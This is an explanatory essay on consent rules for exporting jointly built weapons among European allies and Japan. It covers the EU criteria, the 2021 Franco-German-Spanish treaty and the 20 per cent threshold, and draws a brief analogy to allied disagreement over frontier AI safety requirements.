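# Coordinating AI safety requirements among allies who build systems together under different rules

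## Why allies who build weapons together end up in dispute

Allied states often build weapons together. In a joint programme, two or more states share the cost, design and production of one system, such as a helicopter or a missile, and each buys part of the output. France and Germany have done this since the 1960s, when they built the Transall transport aircraft and the Milan anti-tank missile. They later built the Tiger and NH90 helicopters, then the A400M transport aircraft and the Meteor air-to-air missile, some of them with other partners.

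Allies who build weapons together agree on one design, but each keeps its own law on who may buy the weapons and its own policy on how armed forces may use them. European governments have argued over the consequences for about fifty years, and have tried to limit the disputes with vetoes, treaties and percentage thresholds. Their experience is relevant to AI because allied governments now rely on the same few advanced models, most of them from American companies, but disagree on the requirements a model must meet to count as safe.

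### Why a joint programme needs exports

Developing a combat aircraft costs roughly the same whether the factory then builds a hundred or a thousand, so each aircraft gets cheaper as the production run gets longer. In an invented example, development costs €10 billion. A state that pays for it alone and buys 100 aircraft carries €100 million of development cost on each one. If a second state joins, pays half and orders 100 of its own, the figure falls to €50 million. If foreign customers then buy another 200 and pay a full share in the price, it falls to €25 million. The real saving is smaller, because partners who want different things add cost and foreign buyers bargain, but it is why governments join these projects and look for export customers.

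A 2020 French Senate report on the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), the fighter that France, Germany and Spain planned to build together, concluded that the partners' own forces could not get the equipment at an affordable price without sales abroad. It judged the European market too small to repay the investment, partly because many European governments buy from outside Europe. This dependence on exports can be quite direct. *L'ombre d'un doute* (Géhin and Quéau, 2021), by two researchers at a Brussels peace institute, describes how the French armed forces minister hurried to Qatar in November 2019 after the emir threatened to cancel a €2 billion order for 490 French infantry fighting vehicles. Losing that order would have endangered the French army's own modernisation.

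Partners also want different things from exports. Mölling and Maulny (2020) interviewed French and German officials and industry staff off the record for *Consent, Dissent, Misunderstandings*. The French interviewees saw arms sales as a way to cut development costs and as a tool of foreign policy, as in France's partnerships with Australia and Saudi Arabia. The German approach was more risk-averse and less strategic. Partners also compete over workshare, the part of the design and production that each one's industry receives. According to the Sénat, French aircraft makers needed a fighter project, while for German and Spanish firms FCAS was more a chance to gain skills. A partner that joins mainly to gain skills loses less when an export sale falls through.

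### One switch, two borders

Suppose a German company makes an electrical switch for military vehicles. It sells the switch to a French company, which fits it into an armoured vehicle and sells the vehicle to the army of a Gulf state.

To send the switch to France, the German company needs an export licence, which is a government's permission to send a controlled item or technology abroad. EU rules also require a licence to send controlled software and technical data electronically. Before granting a licence, a government normally asks for an end-use certificate, the buyer's written commitment on who will use the item, for what, and whether the buyer may pass it on. German certificates usually include a promise not to send the item on to a third country without Berlin's permission. Such permission from a supplier state is called re-export consent.

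Now the French company wants to ship the finished vehicle. It needs a French export licence, and the French government will want an end-use certificate from the Gulf state. It also needs German consent because of the switch. Two governments must approve the sale, one of them only because of a part worth a few euros. The Sénat complained that a German gasket or switch was enough to give Berlin a legal veto over a largely French product. Licence requests sometimes took more than a year, some companies paid heavy late fees or lost contracts, and some French manufacturers began to design products with no German components.

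Shipping the switch from Germany to France is seldom difficult. The German federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) reports that it issues collective licences for joint projects with EU and NATO partners. Each licence covers any number of shipments up to a set value, and companies can extend it to a total of ten years. In 2025 the government granted 140 collective licences worth €5.36 billion, of which 80, worth €4.75 billion, continued older ones. The disputes arise over the final sale to what German officials call a third country, which is a state outside the EU, NATO and a small group that Germany treats like NATO members (Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland).

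### The same texts, opposite decisions

It would be natural to put these disputes down to a lack of common rules. In fact France and Germany have long had common rules. The main European text is the Council of the EU's *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2008), under which each member state must assess every application for a military export licence case by case against eight criteria. In their current wording, from 2025, they come to this:

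1. International obligations. The state must refuse a licence that would breach an embargo or a treaty.
2. Human rights and the laws of war. It must refuse if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the item for internal repression or for serious violations of either body of law.
3. The buyer's internal situation. It must refuse items that would provoke or prolong an armed conflict there.
4. Regional peace. It must refuse if there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the item aggressively against another country or to press a territorial claim by force.
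5. The security of member states and their allies.
6. The buyer's record on terrorism, alliances and international law.
7. Diversion, meaning the risk that the item ends up with the wrong user or in the wrong country.
8. Whether the purchase would seriously hamper the buyer's economic development.

Criteria 1 to 4 require a government to refuse a sale once it finds the breach or danger they describe. Criteria 5 to 8 require it only to take the matter into account. In both cases the government makes the assessment itself. Article 4 leaves the decision to each state's "national discretion", and Article 3 lets any state be stricter than the others. Article 10 allows a government to consider its economic interests, but these must not affect how it applies the criteria. If a state wants to approve a sale essentially identical to one that another state refused within the past three years, it must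 consult that state and explain its reasons, but it may then go ahead.

Allies in a dispute have no higher authority to appeal to. Géhin and Quéau point out that the EU's Court of Justice has no jurisdiction over foreign and security policy, and that some national courts treat the Common Position as political guidance. The Council's User's Guide on interpreting the criteria is not binding.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014 and with 118 parties as of May 2026, has a similar design. Article 6 forbids certain transfers outright, such as arms that the exporting state knows would be used for genocide or war crimes, and Article 7 requires a risk assessment for everything else. *Arming International Crimes* (2026), by the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a Berlin legal organisation that campaigns against German arms exports to Israel, compares the treaty's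 threshold for refusal, an "overriding risk", with the "clear risk" threshold in the EU Common Position. Germany's own guidelines add a third test, "sufficient suspicion" of misuse for repression or other systematic human rights abuses, which the German government describes as stricter than the European one. An official could apply the three tests to the same facts and get different answers without misreading any of them.

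Saudi Arabia is the standard example. In late 2018 Germany stopped granting new licences for arms to the kingdom, citing the murder of the Saudi dissident Jamal Khashoggi and the war in Yemen, which fall under criteria 2 and 4 of the Common Position. France kept selling. Its ministers argued that the weapons France had licensed were on Saudi territory to defend it against Houthi attacks, and that there was no evidence of Saudi forces deliberately attacking civilians. German refusals then affected exports of weapons that other countries had built with German parts, and the French economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, said joint programmes with Germany were meaningless if they were subject to export bans.

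Géhin and Quéau's licence figures for 2018 show the same gap. France issued 159 licences for Saudi Arabia and Germany 15; for Egypt, France issued more than a hundred and Germany 35. As they acknowledge, part of the gap reflects where each country's companies look for customers, so the figures overstate the difference in policy. The German stop was also incomplete, since Berlin approved two new licences, worth €831,000, in the first half of 2019.

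### How France and Germany license exports

Some of the divergence comes from procedure. The French and German columns below are based on Géhin and Quéau's 2021 account, and the German column also draws on the German government's latest report.

| | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The law bans exports of war material unless the state grants a licence | The law bans exports of war weapons (62 listed entries) unless the state grants a licence. For other military equipment, exporters have a right to a licence unless the state can show a danger to security, peace or foreign relations |
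| Who decides | The prime minister, on the advice of an interministerial committee, the CIEEMG | The economics ministry for war weapons and its export office for the rest; a cabinet committee takes the politically weighty cases |
| Published guidance | Broad themes in an annual report | The Political Principles, last revised in June 2019, which do not bind in law |
| Sales of war weapons to third countries | Case by case | Refusal, unless special foreign or security interests favour the sale |
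| Courts | Neither companies nor campaigners can contest a licensing decision | Exporters can in theory contest a refusal, but only for equipment other than war weapons |
| Parliament | An annual report | Two reports a year and written notice of major decisions, but no vote |

In the French committee, the armed forces ministry looks at the effect on French and allied forces, the foreign ministry at treaty commitments, and the economics ministry at the benefit to industry and whether the customer can pay. Each then gives a favourable, unfavourable or conditionally favourable opinion. Géhin and Quéau could find no public document explaining how the committee weighs these opinions or whether a ministry that identifies a risk must object. French courts decline to review the decisions because they regard them as acts of government, inseparable from the conduct of foreign relations.

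Germany's presumption of refusal applies only to war weapons for third countries. For other equipment, the German authorities carry the burden of proof, and Germany issued about 11,000 licences over five years, compared with France's 5,000. The table therefore doesn't show that Germany is strict and France lax across the board. But the presumption is a problem for joint programmes, because most of what they produce is war weapons and many of the customers they hope for are third countries.

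Oversight of arms exports by parliament and the courts differs less between France and Germany than French complaints about Berlin might suggest. The jurist Isabelle Ley (2026) argues in *Unter Kontrolle* that Germany too has left arms exports largely to the executive, and that the Bundestag (the federal parliament) has no say and court review is hard to obtain. The politics around the decisions does differ. The Sénat traced German criticism of arms sales back to the late 1960s and found it rooted in the churches and the trade unions, while Mölling and Maulny reported no public criticism in France of the German policy. The Sénat also argued that German rules were more changeable than strict, and that decisions followed domestic politics more than the European criteria. The Sénat was speaking for an aggrieved partner, but later events lend its account some support.

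### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The text of Germany's export guidelines has not changed since 2019. In the preamble, the Bundesregierung (2019) aimed to keep its export policy restrictive. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to align arms exports more closely with Germany's foreign, economic and security interests and to speed up approvals. That August it set up a National Security Council, which on 1 January 2026 took over the work of the Federal Security Council, the cabinet committee that had decided the most sensitive cases.

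The government also made more use of general licences, standing permissions that replace case-by-case applications for defined kinds of goods and destinations. General Licence No. 48 covers certain military goods for Ukraine and six Gulf states, including Saudi Arabia. According to a paper by the Bundestag's research service, a new version took effect on 1 April 2026 and requires companies to report whether the goods are war weapons. Some newspapers inferred that war weapons could now be exported without individual review, but this is disputed. In the first half of 2026 the government approved exports worth €15.5 billion, up from €5.4 billion a year earlier, according to the Bundestag's *Rüstungsexporte im ersten Halbjahr 2026* (2026). A few large projects can greatly change such totals, so the increase alone does not prove a change of policy. The trend also predates this government. Fuhrhop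 (2025), in *Rüstungsexporte als Instrument deutscher Sicherheitspolitik*, found that German exports beyond the EU and NATO had grown over 25 years, under rules that make such sales the exception.

A joint programme outlasts many governments, which makes it hard for partners to plan around each other's export policies. A French company that planned its Gulf sales around German policy in 2019 would have expected refusals. By 2026 that expectation would have been wrong, and German policy could still tighten again.

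The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025) revised the criteria in April 2025. Among other things, governments must now consider whether a buyer has effective export controls if it will build the goods into products for sale abroad, as in the case of the German switch. Under a new paragraph, partners in joint defence projects "may use facilitating mechanisms" to reach export decisions, and the Council encourages them to consult each other on risk, but the paragraph does not require them to do either. The firmer commitments are in separate treaties, chiefly the Agreement on Defence Export Controls that France, Germany and Spain signed in 2021. The next review of the Common Position is due by April 2030.

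### Buyers, uses and tests

Partners argue over who may buy the system, how it may be used, and what tests it must pass. The dispute over buyers is the one that reaches the newspapers. The three disputes arise at different times and need different remedies.

Disputes over how a weapon will be used begin during design, while disputes over buyers usually break out later, when the design is finished and a customer is waiting. When European partners planned a medium-altitude drone, Germany wanted it for observation and intelligence, and France wanted one that could fight. An agreement on export customers would not have settled this disagreement, which came from different ideas of what armed forces are for. The Sénat described France as intervening far from home and Germany as concerned almost exclusively with protecting its own territory and population, with a parliament that must approve any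 foreign deployment.

Disputes over tests and standards can look trivial, but they are expensive. German interviewees told Mölling and Maulny that German tanks must meet the rules for civilian workplaces, so that a gunner in late pregnancy could operate one without harm to her health. If the standard size of a crew cabin changes, a ship's length, width and engine may have to change with it. The interviewees complained that each rule made sense individually, but that together the rules kept the procurement system from delivering on time and within budget. A partner whose own law contains no such rule still shares the cost of a design that meets it.

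Governments now face versions of all three disputes over AI. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A safety requirement is a condition on testing, safeguards, monitoring or use that a model must meet before or during its release. Allies disagree about which models these requirements should cover, who should check compliance, and whether the requirements belong in law, as in the EU's AI Act, or in developers' own policies. Most allies that depend on a frontier model are also in a weaker position than the partners in a fighter programme, because they have neither funded nor built any part of it. France and Germany each pay for and build part of a joint aircraft, so each has something to withhold.

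## Deciding which partner can block a sale

Every partner in a joint programme makes parts the others need, so any of them can block a sale by refusing to release its parts. Partners usually try to settle in advance when a government may do this, through a consent rule that sets out who must agree, or who may object, before anyone sells the jointly built system to a third country. Allies have used five such rules, some at the same time.

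| Consent rule | Example | Who can stop a sale |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier state controls its parts wherever they go | US arms regulations | The supplier state, alone |
| Every partner must agree | Eurofighter | In practice, any partner |
| Partners promise not to obstruct each other | Debré-Schmidt agreements, 1971 and 1972 | A partner that pleads exceptional circumstances |
| Partners may object only in exceptional cases, and must do so quickly | 2021 agreement between France, Germany and Spain | A partner whose direct interests or national security the sale compromises |
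| Partners promise support within their national laws, and change the laws where necessary | The British, Italian and Japanese fighter | A partner whose law forbids the sale, or whose security it affects |

### Control that follows the part

Unless allies agree otherwise, each supplier state keeps control of what it supplied. The US version of this control is particularly far-reaching. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a foreign company that holds a controlled American item generally needs the US government's permission before passing it on, even after building the item into a weapon of its own. One American component can therefore give the US government a veto over later sales of the whole weapon. Germany's control over the switch in the French armoured vehicle works in much the same way.

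France encountered the American rule in 2018, when it wanted to sell Egypt the Scalp, a cruise missile that British forces call Storm Shadow. Army Technology reported that the missile contained American parts and that Washington refused to allow the sale. The United States was not a partner in the missile and had made France no promise about how it would use its veto.

The rule is reasonable because a government that releases sensitive technology will want a say in where it ends up, and an end-use certificate from the first buyer is weak protection once the part is inside someone else's missile. But when the supplier state refuses a sale, it loses only the sale of a component while the manufacturer loses the sale of a weapon, so manufacturers respond by designing their weapons without that supplier's parts.

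French companies did this to Germany too. Descôtes (2019), in *Vom „German-free“ zum gegenseitigen Vertrauen*, wrote that problems with German licences affected exports to Senegal, India, Indonesia and Niger as well as to the countries fighting in Yemen. Descôtes was the French ambassador in Berlin and was arguing France's case, but her central argument is still useful. She wrote that Europeans want a competitive arms industry, modest defence budgets, and the right of each state to block exports of jointly made goods, and that they can have only two of these. To do without exports, they would have to spend at least 4 per cent of GDP on defence permanently. NATO members agreed in 2025 to aim for 3.5 per cent on core defence by 2035, so the choice is less stark than when she wrote.

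A government can also reject the supplier's claim outright. In 1987, while Britain and its partners were planning a European fighter, the British minister Archie Hamilton told the Commons that the government did not accept that another country's jurisdiction might extend to British defence equipment (Hansard, *European Fighter Aircraft*). This is a respectable legal position, but it doesn't help a factory that needs more parts. Hamilton was more practical about purchasing. He said companies from outside the programme could in principle supply it, but the partners would encourage them to team up with a company from inside.

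Countries that rely on another state's frontier AI models resemble France in the Scalp missile case more than they resemble partners in a joint programme. Their supplier has promised them little about when it will cut them off.

### Four governments, one aircraft

The fighter Hamilton was discussing became the Eurofighter Typhoon. Eurofighter's *The Programme* lists its four partner nations as the UK, Germany, Spain and Italy. They set out the export rules in a general memorandum of understanding, and the defence minister Roger Freeman summarised those rules in a written answer to the Commons (Hansard, 1994). During development, companies had to inform the partner nations before selling the aircraft, or the right to build it, to anyone else. The partner nations could then tell the companies not to go ahead, or attach conditions.

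Freeman was describing only the development phase, and he did not say whether one nation could do this alone. In practice, one government's refusal has been enough to hold up a sale long after development ended, as happened when Germany refused a sale to Saudi Arabia. When Turkey wanted to buy 40 Typhoons through the UK in 2025, Germany sent a written authorisation, according to Shephard's *Turkey moves step closer to Eurofighter purchase with UK and Germany agreements*.

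A unanimity rule appeals to a parliament about to pay for an aircraft because the country can block sales that would put the aircraft in a war it opposes. Partners have reason to use this veto carefully, since a partner that blocks an export usually loses its own factories' share of the work. With the power to impose conditions, a worried partner can ask for limits on a sale instead of blocking it.

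The chance of a refusal grows with the number of partners who can block a sale. Suppose a seller needs the agreement of three partners, each of which would turn down one customer in ten. If all three object to the same customers, the seller loses 10 per cent of its possible sales. If their objections never overlap, it loses 30 per cent. If their objections are independent, it loses about 27 per cent, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.73. A partner with a much stricter policy than the rest makes this worse, since its policy becomes the policy of the whole programme.

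### The promise of 1971 and 1972

France and Germany had tried to avoid this. Their defence ministers, Michel Debré and Helmut Schmidt, concluded an agreement on exports of jointly built equipment, which the two sides signed on 7 December 1971 and 7 February 1972, according to B2's *Les accords Debré-Schmidt sur les exportations de matériels militaires produits en commun* (2019). Under Article 2, neither government would oppose the other's exports from joint projects except in exceptional circumstances. Finabel, a centre that promotes cooperation between European armies, describes the promise as covering the supply of components as well as finished weapons.

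The reasoning was that two governments with comparable controls need not both check every sale. The selling government takes responsibility for the decision, and its partner trusts it to have checked the sale. Descôtes wrote that this trust had lasted for decades and that France, for its part, still granted German companies licences quickly.

Géhin and Quéau give three reasons why the agreements needed replacing. The agreements covered only seven projects, all under way at signing. They did not specify which circumstances would count as exceptional. The two countries had also since taken on new obligations, above all under the EU Common Position and the Arms Trade Treaty.

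The promise covered only seven joint projects, so it was little help with French products that contained German parts. In 2012 and 2014, for example, Berlin stopped German subcontractors from supplying parts for two French armoured vehicles, the VAB and the Aravis, that French companies were selling to two countries, one of them Saudi Arabia. More joint work was also taking this form, with companies buying from each other across the border outside any project the governments had set up.

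### From a shared understanding to a treaty

In the Treaty of Aachen, signed on 22 January 2019, France and Germany committed to a common approach to arms exports from joint projects. Their officials had already exchanged letters on it that month. The two governments' short common understanding from 2019, *France-Germany industrial cooperation in the defence field*, contains most of what later became law: a promise not to object except in exceptional cases, a two-month limit, high-level talks and a permanent body for consultation. It names the two projects the governments most wanted to protect, the next fighter and the next tank.

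Shephard's *France, Germany break impasse on arms exports* reported that President Macron announced a legally binding deal on arms exports in Toulouse on 16 October 2019. The two governments brought it into force a week later through an exchange of letters. Finabel recorded criticism in both countries from people who feared that the deal would let one partner sell jointly built weapons to governments with bad human rights records. Only France and Germany were parties to the deal, and Géhin and Quéau asked what would happen to projects that included other partners.

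The Agreement on Defence Export Controls, which France, Germany and Spain signed on 17 September 2021, partly settles which partner can block a sale. It covers any programme in which at least two of its parties take part. The three states applied it provisionally from the day they signed. France ratified it in November 2021 and Germany in February 2022, and it entered into force when Spain followed on 9 June 2022. The UK joined on 5 December 2025. These dates come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2023).

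Hill (2025), in *UK signs up to European defence export treaty*, reports that Britain asked to join the treaty on 18 April 2023 and that the French government accepted the request on 25 June 2025. No party seems to have opposed Britain's accession in public, and Hill suspects the delay reflected a lack of political will after Brexit. Article 6 requires existing parties to agree unanimously to any new member, which must belong to the EU, the European Free Trade Association, or an older framework agreement on restructuring Europe's defence industry. Britain qualified through the framework agreement.

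### The 2021 agreement, step by step

The UK government's English text, *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2025), has separate procedures for programmes that governments set up and projects that companies set up. Article 1 covers the government programmes. Suppose France, Germany and Spain have built a drone together, and a French company sees a possible customer in the Gulf.

1. France informs Germany and Spain well before formal negotiations begin. It sends them what they need to analyse the sale, including the conditions under which it thinks the sale would respect each partner's European and international commitments.
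2. Germany and Spain may not oppose the sale unless it compromises their direct interests or their national security, and even then only in exceptional situations.
3. If Germany intends to object, it must tell the others as soon as possible, and at most two months after it learned of the proposed export. If it learned on 1 March, it has until 1 May.
4. The governments concerned immediately hold high-level consultations, compare their analyses and look for a solution.
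5. Germany, as the objector, must make every effort to propose alternatives. Article 1 contains no examples, but a less capable version or tighter conditions on the buyer would be natural candidates.

Article 1 has no provision for failed talks, and none that treats a partner's silence after two months as consent. It is also somewhat unclear when the two months begin. France must give notice of the *possibility* of a sale, perhaps years before a contract, but the period runs from the day a partner learns of the *proposed* export. A government that wanted more time could argue that notice of a possible sale does not start the period.

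Requiring early notice is still an improvement. A supplier government that first hears of a sale when the licence application arrives must either approve it or wreck a signed contract. If the government hears before negotiations start, its doubts can affect which customer the company approaches and what it offers.

Article 2 covers cooperation between companies, such as a French and a German firm that develop a gun turret together. Governments did not design these projects and may know little about them, so Annex 1 to the agreement sets out a process with two stages.

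In the recognition stage, the companies write a joint description of their project and submit it to their governments. All the governments must agree that the project qualifies. It has to be in the interest of each of them, help to integrate their defence industries and involve continuing cooperation rather than a one-off purchase. It can be new or already running. The governments then tell the companies exactly what the recognition covers. The companies must report any change to the project, and if any government considers it significant, all the governments examine the project again.

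In the licensing stage, the companies apply to their own authorities for each export and cite the recognised project. A government that supplies parts may object only on the same exceptional grounds as in Article 1, and within the same two months. It must also join high-level talks. But Article 2 does not require the seller to give notice before negotiations or the objector to propose alternatives.

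Under the UK government's *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2026), the Ministry of Defence decides which programmes fall under Article 1 and checks the project files for Article 2. The exporter must begin the "intended end use" box on its application with the word URGENT and the article number. Otherwise, officials process the application as an ordinary one.

Recognition gives every government concerned a veto at a stage when using it does little harm, because no customer is waiting and no factory depends on the order. A government with doubts about a project can refuse to recognise it, or recognise only part of it, and the companies can then decide whether to go on together. Once a government recognises a project, it gives up most of its freedom to object later. The bargain therefore depends on governments judging today which customers the companies will want to sell to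 in fifteen years, and governments are not very good at predicting this.

### What the 2021 agreement leaves unsettled

Neither the agreement nor its annexes define "direct interests", although the whole promise depends on the phrase. When the UK joined, British officials said that Article 1 ensures no party blocks joint exports on "purely political grounds", according to Strong & Herd's *Notice to Exporters 2025/32*, in which the trade consultancy quotes the official notice. This interpretation settles the easy cases. A minister can't object to a sale because of a regional election, but a state with troops stationed next to the buyer probably can.

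Human rights are the hard case, and they were among the reasons Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia in 2018. If German officials find a clear risk that a buyer will use a jointly built weapon for serious violations of the laws of war, the EU Common Position requires them to refuse a licence for the German parts. But under the 2021 agreement Germany may object only if the sale compromises its direct interests or national security, and harm to civilians in a third country does not obviously count as either.

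Germany could reply that obeying European law is one of its direct interests, and cite the preamble, in which the parties recall the Common Position and recognise that each of them controls exports under its national laws and political principles. France could object that any refusal under the eight criteria would then count as exceptional, and the promise would be meaningless.

The wording supports either reading. Géhin and Quéau point out that agreements of this kind do not displace EU or international law, which helps the German side of the argument. The UK Ministry of Defence also helped that side when it told peers, in its *Government Response to Lords International Agreements Committee 13th Report*, that the agreement creates an "expectation" that states will look favourably on joint exports, subject to their existing national and international legal obligations. This qualified expectation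 is much weaker than the assurance in the notice to exporters a month earlier.

Nobody arbitrates a dispute over a particular sale. The governments that disagree set up an ad hoc body with themselves as its only members. The permanent body in Article 4 is for consultation on general questions about how the agreement works. Descôtes's paper helps to explain why France would not want a higher authority. She argued that a European body for arms exports would mean an unprecedented transfer of sovereignty, give other states a veto over a country's defence policy, and spread secret information about equipment too widely. She added that Germany might find its own favoured exports blocked.

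Without a judge, the main restraint on each party is the threat that another will leave. Any party can withdraw on six months' notice, though it must still honour its commitments on licences that companies requested before the withdrawal took effect. Géhin and Quéau, assessing the 2019 deal, saw some value in this threat. A government that insists on very sensitive sales puts its partner in political and legal difficulty and may drive it out of the agreement, so it has a reason to hold back. They still thought that the two countries had mostly agreed to disagree. In their view, the deal could have included a common end-use certificate or staff exchanges between the ministries that assess risk, either of which might have brought the two countries' judgements closer together.

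Each state also continues to license under its own law. Under the British guidance, officials will assess every application against the UK's usual criteria and will "not normally refuse" one that falls under the agreement. The promise is therefore a strong presumption in favour of the partner's sale within the national licensing system.

The promise also restrains only the government that supplies parts. The state from whose territory the finished product leaves still decides on that export for itself, and Annex 1 puts this decision outside Article 2. The French company Nicolas Industrie, which made heavy towing vehicles, was a subcontractor to Germany's Rheinmetall on an order for the Saudi armed forces. Berlin blocked the export, and according to French press reports that Géhin and Quéau cite, the company lost half its jobs. A rule against obstruction by suppliers would not have helped,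 because the refusal came from the main contractor's government. Under the current guidance, the UK will at least notify its partners when it refuses a licence for a product of recognised cooperation that contains parts they had cleared for re-export. A partner that cares about exports should therefore push for final assembly on its own territory, even if that means a smaller workshare elsewhere.

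Italy is the most awkward gap in the treaty's coverage. It is one of the four Eurofighter nations and, as an EU member, could apply to join, but the Dutch Treaty Database lists only France, Germany, Spain and the UK as parties. Article 1 applies between parties that share a programme. If Britain proposes a Typhoon sale, Germany and Spain have two months to object and can do so only on exceptional grounds. Neither limit applies to Italy, whose position still rests on the older four-nation arrangements, so the treaty removes only some of the uncertainty from Britain's Typhoon exports.

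The UK Parliament had a chance to raise these points after the government laid the agreement before both Houses on 1 September 2025. The House of Lords International Agreements Committee published its report on 21 October, and the period for objections ended nine days later, according to UK Parliament's *Agreement, signed at Paris on 17 September 2021, on defence export controls* (2025). In a conclusion that Hill quotes, the committee welcomed the agreement, finding that it kept the rigour of British controls and could avoid some of the problems of multinational supply chains. It reported the treaty to the House for information and did not make its support conditional on answers about direct interests, arbitration or Italy.

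The government published its reply on 5 January 2026, a month after the UK had joined. The ministry agreed with the committee and repeated that Britain would continue to assess each application under its own criteria. Pollard (2025), the minister responsible, had given Parliament the same assurance about sovereignty when he announced the accession. The reply does not define "direct interests", explain what happens if consultations fail, or mention Italy. British exporters will therefore have to wait until a partner first invokes "direct interests" to find out what the phrase means. Even then they may not learn much, because the agreement does not require governments to publish their objections.

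### Changing the law at home: Japan and GCAP

The UK, Italy and Japan plan to have a fighter ready by 2035 under the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). Britain is the only one of the three in the 2021 agreement, and Japan does not qualify for membership, so the partners wrote their own export terms in a treaty they signed in Tokyo on 14 December 2023. All three parliaments had approved it by November 2024, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *GCAP Joint Statement* (2024), and it has been in force since that December.

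Article 50 of the *Convention on the Establishment of the “Global Combat Air Programme”* (text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) covers exports. Each party must support another's plan to export "to the maximum extent possible", but only within the limits of its own laws and commitments, and it may weigh its direct national security interests. If one party has concerns about a customer, the three begin high-level consultations without undue delay.

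This resembles the 2021 agreement, but a partner can object only on grounds of national security, whereas a party to the 2021 agreement can also cite its direct interests. The promise is looser in other respects. It sets no two-month limit and does not require the objector to propose alternatives. Most importantly, a partner must support a sale only as far as its own regulations permit, so a government whose law forbids a sale can refuse without breaking the treaty.

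Article 51 goes further than the 2021 agreement on machinery by requiring the parties to create a common mechanism for exports. The programme's international agency will run it as far as national laws allow, and a further arrangement between the governments will set out the details. Disputes between the parties, including those over a lost export order, go only to consultation. For contracts with industry, by contrast, the treaty provides a conciliation committee and, whenever possible, an arbitration clause.

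National law limits the promise, so its value depended heavily on Japan, which had long restricted arms exports. Japan therefore had to change its rules, and has been doing so in steps. Chavez (2026), in *Japan shrugs off GCAP delays, fast-tracks export rules for future warplane*, described the government pressing ahead with the export rules in March, amid reports that the programme's costs had tripled. In April the cabinet revised the arms transfer rules to allow exports of lethal weapons in principle. A further revision may come by the end of 2026, according to *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that cites the Asahi Shimbun. The government is considering provisions on research and development that assume exports from the start.

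Unlike the other consent rules, changing the law first deals with the cause of the dispute. If the partners' laws permit roughly the same sales, they have less need for a rule about objections. But Japan made its April change by cabinet resolution, and a later cabinet could reverse it in the same way. A government source told the Asahi that the old wording dated from the Liberal Democratic Party's coalition with Komeito, a party that was cautious about arms exports, and no longer fitted the present government's policy. The change of coalition helped to make exports possible, so another change could lead to new restrictions well before the fighter reaches its first foreign customer.

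The partners have eased shipments among themselves and begun to admit observers. *NTE 2026/19*, from Britain's Export Control Joint Unit, announced a wider general licence in September 2026. The licence covers specified goods and technology for the three partners and for countries in the supply chain, and allows limited activities for observers. It does not settle who may buy the finished aircraft. Canada became the first observer in July. Observer status gives it "enhanced insight" into the programme, including its governance and security requirements, according to AIN's *Canada Joins GCAP Fighter Program as First Observer Nation* (2026). Only parties have the rights in Article 50, so an observer has no say over exports.

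Germany has also shown interest. Tokyo was considering its response at the end of October, according to *Japan Weighs Response to German Interest in GCAP Fighter Program* (2026). Under Article 49, the three partners must agree unanimously to open negotiations with a newcomer, and again to admit it. If Germany joined, it would bring its presumption against selling war weapons to third countries into a programme whose export clause defers to national law. The 2021 agreement, with its two-month limit, would then apply between Berlin and London, but not between Berlin and Rome or Tokyo. The present partners have the most influence over German export policy before they admit Germany, while each can still refuse it entry.

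## Counting a partner's parts: the 20 per cent threshold

A part like the German switch in the French armoured vehicle belongs to no joint programme or recognised project, so the first two articles of the 2021 agreement do not cover it. For such parts, Article 3 sets a de minimis threshold of 20 per cent. A supplier state agrees not to hold up a system's export if the parts it supplies make up less than that share of the system's value. If the German parts in the vehicle fall below the threshold, Germany must license them without delay and leave the judgement about the buyer to France.

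### What the rule covers

Article 3 applies to a part that a manufacturer in one party's territory developed and a manufacturer in another party's territory will build into a weapon system. In the UK government's English text, the part must also be on the EU's Common Military List, so an ordinary commercial tyre on the French vehicle doesn't count towards the German share.

If a part qualifies, Germany can refuse a licence only on the same exceptional grounds as elsewhere in the agreement. It may ask only for a certificate that the French company is building the part into the vehicle, not for an end-use certificate or a promise against re-export. France alone then assesses whether the sale respects the international and European commitments of all the states concerned. Article 3 has no two-month limit, only the words "without delay".

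The 20 per cent threshold applies to each supplier state separately. A French vehicle with 19 per cent German, 19 per cent Spanish and 19 per cent British parts would be mostly foreign, yet none of the three suppliers could stop a sale except on the exceptional grounds. Annex 2 refers to the national proportion of each party, although the UK government's March 2026 guidance describes the threshold as covering components "from one or more signatory states", which could suggest a combined total.

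Annex 3 lists goods that stay outside the rule whatever they cost:

- machine guns and fully automatic military rifles
- larger guns, howitzers, mortars and anti-tank weapons
- ammunition for these weapons
- bombs, torpedoes, rockets, missiles and mines, with many of their fuzes, warheads, seekers and motors
- chassis and turrets for battle tanks
- engines for manned military aircraft and complete airframes for combat aircraft

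If a German company supplies the gun for the French vehicle, the gun needs an ordinary German licence even if it makes up only 5 per cent of the vehicle's value, and the German government keeps its full say over the sale.

The list closely follows German law. The Bundestag's research service examined the 2019 Franco-German agreement, which had the same 20 per cent rule, in *Das Deutsch-Französische Abkommen vom 21. Oktober 2019 über Ausfuhrkontrollen im Rüstungsbereich* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2019). The service found that the excluded goods largely matched Germany's list of war weapons, so in effect the rule covered only other military equipment, which German law already treated more leniently. The rule narrowed the licensing office's discretion but didn't change the law, so it needed no vote in the Bundestag.

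Germany kept its presumption against exporting war weapons, so it gave up less than the 20 per cent figure suggests. But it did give up the ability to block the sale of a French weapon because of a minor German part, except on the exceptional grounds.

### A worked example

Suppose a French company sells an armoured vehicle to a Gulf state for €4.0 million. It bought €700,000 of military parts, or 17.5 per cent of the value, directly from German companies. It must then look for German parts that arrive inside other suppliers' products.

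Under Annex 2, the final integrator (the company that assembles the finished system) looks only at direct suppliers that account for more than 2 per cent of the total value, which here means more than €80,000. For each one, it counts the parts that the supplier bought directly from Germany.

| What the French company buys | Price | Share of the vehicle | German parts inside | Do they count? | German share so far |
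|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts from German companies | €700,000 | 17.5% | €700,000 | Yes | 17.5% |
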